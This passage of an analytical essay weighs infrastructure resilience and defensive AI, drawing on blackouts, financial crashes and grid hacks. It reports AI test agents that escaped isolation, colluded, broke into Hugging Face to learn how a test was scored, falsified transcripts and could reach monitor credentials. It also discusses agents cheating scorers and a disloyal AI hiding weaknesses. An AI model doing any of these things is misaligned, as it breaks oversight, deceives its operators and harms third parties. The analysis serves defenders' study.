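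A second safeguard failed because of an ordinary mistake. The regional organisation that monitored the wider network had a tool that updated its picture of the network every five minutes. Somebody serviced the tool, failed to restore it properly, and then "went to lunch," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

The cascade across several states didn't begin until just after 4 p.m., so the operators had nearly two hours to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the investigators' final conclusion that FirstEnergy could have done so by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) told the leaders of both countries that the blackout had been preventable. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, North America's grid reliability body, attributes the blackout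 to what people and organisations decided and failed to do, and does not count the alarm failure as a cause.

This largely favours the high-reliability view, although the two failed safeguards are the sort of combination Perrow described. A small separate program that checked every minute whether the alarm software was still running would have helped, and it wouldn't have needed AI. The operators would have been more careful with no alarm system than with one that had failed silently.

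The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, has both missed a real attack and fired on friendly forces. In 1991 it failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error made the system less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed that nobody would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

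During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado, killing both men on board, after the system mistook the jet for a missile aimed at its radar. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticised the largely automatic procedures and the training that taught crews to trust the software.

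These mistakes were more likely because nearly everything the radars tracked was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, while Iraq fired a few dozen missiles at most. The crews had a minute or less to check whether an alarm was false. People formally controlled the decision, but they had too little time and information to make much use of that control.

Millions of computers run the same CrowdStrike security software, which monitors them for signs of attack. The company frequently sends it descriptions of new threats. On 19 July 2024, a fault in one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, which took days in some places.

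Airlines, hospitals and banks failed on the same morning because they had all bought CrowdStrike's security software. CrowdStrike could have sent the faulty update to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour. If the crashes had become obvious in that time, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% of customers would have waited an extra hour for protection against new threats, which usually matters little but might matter a lot during a fast attack. A grid operator that bought its AI monitors from the same company as every other operator would face the same choice between limiting the damage from a faulty update and getting protection sooner.

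### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI unintentionally tested its own monitoring while measuring how well some of its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

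OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer accompanying technical report describe several warnings. The table combines them with Hugging Face's account.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Those in charge of incident response in July did not grasp the significance |
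| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the break-in | Staff did not connect the signals while the attack was running |
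| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and informed the public on 21 July |

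OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers about nine days after the main break-in began, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and about a day after the alert of 19 July. The identification required records from both companies. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system.

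OpenAI's main failures came after detection. A security tool raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and responders correctly traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff then made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In its technical report, OpenAI also blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events," which resembles Perrow's account of accidents. But people saw the warning signs in May, June and early July, and an organisation that shared news of near misses widely would have had a good chance of acting on one of those signs.

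Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorted the company's security alerts and that combining those signals revealed the break-in. AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A defender that hadn't prepared such a model might lose hours while responding to a break-in.

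Detection still came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, says that several security tools had produced signals but nobody had given them the priority they should have had. The attackers had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones." An attacker's mistakes give defenders more chances to notice it, but also more alarms to sort.

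OpenAI had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, and its published claim doesn't include how many false alarms they would have raised. People would also have had to act on the alert, and those who received one in June let the test continue.

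The account of who noticed what inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in its report. The account is still fairly credible because it reflects poorly on the company.

A deliberate attacker would be harder to catch than these agents, which were so active that they crashed one of OpenAI's services. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than human investigators, and they did little to disguise their reasoning. Axios reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems could also read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. A superintelligent attacker trying to stay hidden would presumably target the monitors early, before doing anything they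 might flag.

### Automatic response or human approval

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome in June, because the responders believed they understood what was happening.

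Half an hour is short compared with a break-in that lasts for days, but it is far too long for a cascade. The cascade in Spain took 24 seconds from the first disconnection in Granada to the separation from France, and nobody could have approved each step in that time. But automatic disconnections helped drive that cascade. Automatic response is faster because it removes the pause in which a person might notice that an action is making things worse, which in Perrow's terms tightens the coupling. Requiring human approval loosens the coupling but gives an attacker more time.

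The better choice depends on how likely an alarm is to be real and how much harm a wrong response would do. When only one alarm in a thousand is real, an automatic response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than a thousand times the harm it would cause. Locking a maintenance account for ten minutes may meet that standard, but cutting off a town rarely will. If AI could combine signals so well that half of the alarms were real, the harm prevented would only have to be twice the harm caused, and the grid operator could reasonably automate much more.

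An attacker who learned the rules could exploit either method. If responses were automatic, the attacker could imitate an attack in many places and trick the operator into shutting down its own substations. If people had to approve each response, the attacker could trigger more alarms than they could review. Limiting the number of simultaneous automatic actions, much as circuit breakers limit trading on stock exchanges, would reduce the first danger. Even then, locking 50 accounts could be disastrous during storm repairs, though harmless on a quiet afternoon. All of this assumes that the monitoring AI is loyal to the operator.

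The operator could ask for human approval during the slow part of an attack, while an intruder is still exploring, and use automatic protection for the final seconds. At Hugging Face, the slow part lasted long enough that people could have stepped in. If a more capable attacker shortened it to a few minutes, the operator would have to automate decisions it would rather leave to its staff, which would make its network more tightly coupled.

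## Can AI help defenders loosen and simplify the systems they depend on?

The regional grid operator would have less need for fast automatic responses if failures spread more slowly through its network. It could slow their spread by adding slack, or by removing connections and old software it no longer needs. Either change would help against both accidents and attacks, including attacks nobody has thought of.

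### What slack costs

Suppose two parallel power lines each carry 60% of their safe maximum. If one fails, the other has to carry 120% and soon disconnects as well. If each carries only 45%, the remaining line carries 90% and the failure stops there. But the operator then transmits a quarter less power every day to guard against a failure that may happen once in ten years.

Other ways of loosening a system also cost something in normal times:

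| Method | How it limits a failure | Cost in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | A spare transformer replaces a wrecked one in weeks instead of years | The operator pays for equipment it may never use |
| Spare capacity | Other lines and generators take over from failed ones | Lines and generators earn less than they could |
| Segmented networks | An intruder in the office network can't directly reach the substations | Engineers lose remote access, so repairs take longer |
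| Grid islands | A city with its own generators separates from a failing grid and keeps running | Local generators and controls are expensive |
| Trading halts | Traders get time to check prices before selling | Investors can't sell when they most want to |
| Manual fallback | Crews can run equipment without computers | The operator pays for extra staff and regular practice |

Some of these methods also add complexity. A grid island needs sensors to detect when it should separate and controls to balance its own supply, and either could act at the wrong moment. It is often better to remove something, such as an unused remote-access account. Closing the account leaves fewer connections to understand and one less way in for an attacker, though the operator must first confirm that nobody uses it.

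### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated and found that the program set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

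The Dow Jones index was soon down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer because many automated traders had withdrawn. A few shares sold for a cent or $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

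The causes of the 2010 flash crash are still in dispute. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but he wouldn't have needed to predict the cascade to make it worse.

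Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual shares and stricter halts for the whole market. In March 2020, during the panic over Covid-19, the whole-market halt stopped trading for 15 minutes on four occasions. Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, trading in American shares and funds was halted nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China introduced whole-market halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week. Investors apparently hurried to sell before a halt could trap them, and on 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening.

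Markets can halt trading because most trades can wait. The grid operator can't halt electricity for 15 minutes without causing a blackout, but it can pause changes to its systems, for example by refusing software updates and remote commands while staff investigate an alarm.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen passwords that gave them access to the control systems. That afternoon they took over control-room computers and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, while some staff watched the cursor move across their screens. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, and overwrote the software in devices that passed commands to the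 substations, so the control rooms could no longer close the breakers remotely.

The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, but damaged equipment forced them to run parts of their networks without the usual automation for months.

This worked because the breakers still had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the attack was small enough for the crews to handle. If a company has ten crews and each needs an hour per substation, including travel, the crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours. An attacker with capable AI could probably add targets more easily than a company could add crews.

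Attackers can also plan for manual recovery. In December 2016 hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, and crews again restored power by hand. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable relays that protect equipment. With the relays disabled, crews reconnecting the lines might have wrecked the equipment, but the attempt failed because of mistakes in the hackers' code.

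### Local discretion or central command

The grid operator would face Perrow's dilemma between local and central control when deciding whether to split its network into islands. An engineer at a substation might notice a fault that the control room's instruments miss. But if she disconnects the substation to protect its equipment, she may overload the lines to the next town. Staff in the control room can see the whole network, unless the attacker has cut their communications or falsified their readings.

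Ukraine's crews could use their own judgement fairly safely because the breakers had already opened and the failure was no longer spreading. In a cascade, they would have had only seconds to act. Trading halts avoid this problem by relying on a rule that everyone knows beforehand instead of on commands, though China's experience shows that people may trade in anticipation of a halt.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe the dilemma as a trade-off between complexity and coupling. Decentralising an organisation loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising does the reverse. The flexible arrangement that high-reliability researchers recommend can decay through what the accident researcher Scott Snook called practical drift. In quiet years, staff adapt procedures to make their daily work easier, until their practice no longer matches the written plan. The organisation becomes looser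 without anyone intending it, and fails when an emergency suddenly requires everyone to act together.

AI could compare work logs with written procedures and point out where the two no longer match. It could also recalculate every few minutes where the network should split if necessary, so that each substation would already have instructions if communications failed. The crews would still have to practise, because instructions are of little use to someone who has never closed a breaker by hand.

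### Finding and repairing flaws

AI can help to map hidden dependencies, but the best evidence that it can also remove weaknesses comes from software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

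The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 in *SoK*, a later study of the contest.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, whether a patch or just proof that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, which is still very little compared with the cost of a serious attack.

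A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents, running on a model from early 2025, proof of each planted flaw and asked them to repair it. One agent's patches passed all the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of those. They rejected the other agent's patches for 26 of 57 flaws. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others broke something else. Running the agents cost about $340, but checking their work took two person-weeks. Most of the finalists did better. The winning team's patches were right 84% of the time, but two teams' were right less than a third of the time.

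Much of the contest's outcome also depended on reliability. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the six-day final. Zhang and colleagues judged that another team, which had connected 53 components, over-engineered its system at the expense of reliability. They estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Newer models would probably write better patches, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a complicated repair system from breaking down.

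The contestants have since used their systems on software that people depend on. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android. Many infrastructure suppliers use open-source software, so the fixes may reach operators who never asked for help. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander said that getting permission was the biggest obstacle. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* cites an official's estimate that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. If testing and approval take up most of that time, an AI that writes the patch in 45 minutes will hardly shorten the delay.

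### Rewriting old software

Patches leave the old software in place, but AI may now make replacing it affordable. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on the rewrite at a time, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

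Sumner wanted to get rid of a common kind of bug, in which a program uses memory after releasing it or never releases it. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, though about 4% of Bun's new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where some of the compiler's checks don't apply. The new version fixes 128 bugs that occurred in the old one but introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner says the team has fixed. One came from a temporary number left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

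Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to make the company's model look good. There is some outside evidence that the new version works. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. But Willison noted that as of 19 July, two months after the merge, Bun had not yet put it into a regular release.

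The grid operator would find this hard to copy. Bun's tests included more than a million checks and didn't depend on the programming language, so they also worked on the new version. Software that has run a substation for 25 years may have few tests, and its original authors may have retired. AI could write new tests by observing what the old program does, but those tests would preserve the program's mistakes and miss situations that haven't occurred yet.

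The port did not make Bun simpler either, because Sumner kept the same architecture to reduce the risk of errors. Defenders might gain more from deleting features that nobody uses, but that requires someone to decide that the institution can do without them.

### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas tests check only the cases that somebody runs. An AI can write the proof, and a small, separate program can check each step, so the user doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

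Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most programs. The core of the secure operating system seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but its original proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. AI has made small proofs much easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded 27% of the time in Lean and 82% of the time in Dafny, two languages for writing programs that a computer can verify. Those results are a year old as of October 2026, and newer models would probably do considerably better. But many of the tasks were short programs, while a grid's control software has many interacting parts.

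As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification will take up more of the work. In Ukraine, the hackers used real passwords to order the breakers to open, and control software proven to meet its specification would still have obeyed their commands. Software proven to follow Spain's reactive power rule for wind and solar plants would still have helped raise the voltage before the 2025 blackout.

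Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly, and it did not cover leaks through the timing of operations. Researchers later showed that many common processors leak secrets this way.

Even so, a proof about a small, well-chosen part can make a whole institution easier to understand. Suppose the only link between the operator's office and control networks is a device proven to let measurements out of the control network and nothing in. As long as the hardware works correctly and no forgotten cable bypasses the device, staff can rule out every attack that would send commands through it, which they could never do by adding another monitor.

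### Faster code and slower institutions

AI can write repairs much faster than institutions can check and install them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal after ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

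People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. A person wrote at least one review comment on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring. But that share is a rough measure of quality, and a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Institutions with a lot of old code may therefore gain the least from AI.

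AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more changes, with about 14% more comments on each. Some companies have given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A grid operator could hardly give up human review of the software that controls its breakers.

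*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which used data on more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use didn't.

Their explanation is that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero means one can't replace the other at all. For example, if AI-written code and human review count equally in producing a finished release, then at that elasticity, doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code by barely more. If the result must then pass through another human stage of the same kind, such as a safety approval, the final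 gain is at most 10%.

The grid operator could therefore gain more by speeding up approval than by buying a better model. It could agree in advance which kinds of patches can be installed once they pass automatic tests, and keep a spare substation for testing them. An attacker's code doesn't need anyone's approval, so these bottlenecks slow defenders far more than attackers.

### Who pays for slack?

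An institution that adds slack pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose spare transformers would cost the grid operator €10 million a year and reduce the expected damage from blackouts by €40 million a year. If customers bear 90% of that damage, the operator saves only €4 million a year, so it would lose €6 million a year by buying the transformers, even though society as a whole would gain €30 million.

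After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended better winter protection for power plants, but the advice wasn't binding and many owners did little. In February 2021, a worse cold spell left more than four million homes and businesses there without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

Governments can pay for slack, require it, or let companies charge customers for it. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, because each country would otherwise be tempted to rely on the others' reserves. AI could help regulators estimate which spare parts would prevent the most damage, but someone would still have to accept higher bills in years when nothing went wrong.

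### How AI uses up slack

AI can also remove the slack that defenders already have. Suppose the grid operator keeps 1,000 megawatts of generation in reserve in case its forecasts are wrong. AI halves the forecasting errors, so the operator cuts the reserve to 500 megawatts and saves its customers money. The grid is as safe from bad forecasts as before, but it can no longer survive an attack that disconnects 800 megawatts of generation.

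Similar savings are possible elsewhere. For example, a hospital with better predictions can stock fewer days' worth of medicine. Each decision may look sensible on its own because the records used to justify it come mostly from ordinary days.

Buying the same AI also connects institutions in a new way, because one fault can disrupt many of them at once, as a faulty update did to CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that a weakness in one widely used model can expose every application built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The operator could keep another company's model as a backup, but it would have to pay for both and test its procedures with each.

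### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They consider nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, brittle because the protection may disappear if someone leaks a model or trains an equivalent one. Defences placed where an attack would do its damage don't depend on who has the AI. For example, restricting access to dangerous biological materials hinders terrorists whether or not a chatbot has helped them. In computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for flaws to favour defenders.

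They also associate resilience with leaving control at the lowest possible level, with the organisations and people who use AI. They therefore favour local discretion in Perrow's dilemma. This makes sense for adapting AI to a particular hospital or substation, but it is less convincing for a cascade that crosses several companies' networks in seconds.

The main weakness in their case is its reliance on having time. They expect AI to take decades to transform society because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Their argument therefore wasn't meant to cover a superintelligent attacker, and it gives little guidance on how much resilience would be enough against one.

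Slow adoption could be a problem even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the technology. Regulation, testing and staff training delay a grid operator that wants to use AI, but they hardly delay a criminal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without waiting for any institution to change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers also have to learn by trial and error in the real world, as the makers of self-driving cars did for over two decades. That is a good answer if the attacker wants to run a power grid, but it is weaker if the attacker only wants to switch the grid off.

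If AI improves faster than they expect, the measures they favour would still help, but defenders would have to start early on the ones that take longest. Someone who orders a large power transformer today may wait two years or more for it, and better software won't shorten the wait by much.

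## Can the defenders' AI be both capable and trusted?

The regional grid operator could use AI to simulate its network, watch for intruders and repair its software, but only if the AI is loyal to the operator. Trust in this sense is separate from skill, because a loyal AI may miss a dangerous weakness that a disloyal one might find and not report.

A capable AI is hard to trust because people judge an adviser mainly by checking its work, and they can check only what they understand. An engineer can read every line of a simple program that disconnects an overloaded power line, but nobody can read a large language model that way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. If the model flags three obscure faults that could together black out a city, the engineer can test the claim. But if it rates the network as sound, the engineer would have to analyse the network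 about as thoroughly as the model did to be sure that it had missed nothing.

A weaker model might be easier to check but would miss more. Suppose the network has one serious weakness. A strong model has a 5% chance of missing it and a 2% chance of secretly working against the operator. A weak model has a 40% chance of missing it and a 0.1% chance of disloyalty. If disloyalty does no more harm than a missed weakness, the strong model is better, with about a 7% chance of a bad outcome against 40%. The weak model is better only if disloyalty does more than about 18 times as much harm as a missed weakness. Disloyalty might do less harm than that if the model only advises engineers, but it could easily do more if the model controls every substation.

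These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real chance of disloyalty. But the operator can limit the harm a disloyal model could do, or give it work where disloyalty would be visible.

### Narrow tools with short tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish AI that pursues its own long-term strategy from AI that only produces a particular piece of work, such as a program or a bridge design. They expect most of AI's power to come from the second kind, which by design has no long-term goals and so can't aim to take over the world. They doubt that a firm staffed entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

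The grid operator could follow their advice by using three separate tools, each of which would stop after finishing its task. One would estimate rooftop solar output, another would check the settings of protective equipment, and the third would compare logins with repair schedules.

Recent incidents show that giving an AI a narrow task doesn't always keep its behaviour narrow. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and a badly configured test environment gave the models access to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to failures in the company's own security and two faults in the models, including "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".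 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a similarly small purpose, mainly to learn how a test was scored.

In these cases, a general-purpose model had a short assignment and powerful tools. By contrast, a program that can only output an estimate of solar power can't break into anything, whatever happens inside it. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore convincing for tools that can do very little, but much less convincing for an agent that can run code and go online.

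A tool with no harmful aims can also fail badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes software from the health records company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input revealed the doctor's conclusion in the test records, but in hospitals the software had to make its prediction before the doctor had reached one.

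Splitting the work into narrow tasks also makes it harder to notice interactions between them. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the measures that reduced the oscillations helped push up the voltage. A tool responsible only for oscillations would have approved those measures. Somebody would have to combine the tools' results, which requires the broad understanding that the operator was trying not to entrust to an AI.

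### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some problems are very hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. If an AI claims that a particular set of three faults would cause a blackout, the operator can test the claim with a single simulation, without repeating the AI's search. The AI's loyalty hardly matters, because a false claim would fail the test.

This protects the operator against false warnings but not against missing ones. If 1,660 sets were dangerous, a disloyal AI could report 1,659 of them and leave out the one an attacker planned to use. Every item on the list would pass its test. The operator would have to repeat the search without that AI to discover the omission.

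A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every case. Suppose an AI writes control software and a proof that the software never closes a breaker onto a line where crews are working. If the AI skipped an awkward case, the proof checker would reject the proof. The specification or the hardware could still be at fault, but the operator can ignore the AI's motives. Barak and Edelman suggest that people helped by short-term AI could vastly expand the use of software proven secure in this way.

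Now suppose a government asks the same AI how to reorganise its energy ministry to cope better with a crisis. The AI recommends merging the emergency planning team with the team that licenses power stations, and gives sensible reasons. No program can check this advice. Experienced officials may disagree about it, and much of what matters, such as which two people sort out problems by phone, may not be written down. Barak and Edelman likewise argue that nobody can confidently assess a leader's strategy until someone has carried it out.

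Even then, the evidence arrives slowly. Suppose the merger doubles the ministry's average rate of serious failures from one every ten years to one every five. The merged ministry would still have a 37% chance of getting through its first five years without a serious failure, compared with 61% for the old one. Five years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the advice was good, and by then the officials who knew the old arrangement might have left.

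Barak and Edelman would keep the AI as an adviser that must explain how each decision improves something people can measure. This rules out advice that people would have to follow blindly, but a measurable improvement can hide a loss elsewhere. The merger, for example, might speed up licensing by removing the only staff with time to spare in an emergency. A more cautious ministry could try the merger in one region first and keep the old team for a year, but this would cost money and delay the benefits.

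Advice about changing how people work could be some of the most valuable that AI gives defenders, because adding slack to an institution and removing needless connections usually require such changes. But AI is easiest to trust with work that a machine can check, such as code and settings.

### AI researchers with a scoreboard

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how much AI can achieve when its work is easy to score. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinions, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and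 received a score from a separate program.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method got no credit unless it improved the result on every test. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general tasks, and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

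On that hidden test, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score.

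Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The separate scoring and the hidden test made cheating less rewarding, but the program that approved each method's code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared any blind spot the agents had.

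This is encouraging for defenders, because AI might help to make other AI more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly match the released model's scores on the ten behaviours, using only about 2,400 training examples. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests could already measure, which is why they consider the work comparatively safe to automate. Existing tests can't yet measure disloyalty in a model that knows its operator's network better than the operator does.

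### Five safeguards and one shared fault

The operator could also have several models check each other, so that one disloyal or mistaken model would do less damage. If five safeguards each stop half of attacks and fail independently, only about 3% of attacks get through (0.5^5). But if there is also a 10% chance that a single cause disables all five, such as training data that never included a certain kind of attack, then an attack succeeds in that 10% of cases and in 3% of the rest, or about 13% overall.

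| Safeguards, each stopping half of attacks | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault | 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Three | 12.5% | 13.4% | 21% |
| Five | 3.1% | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Ten | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

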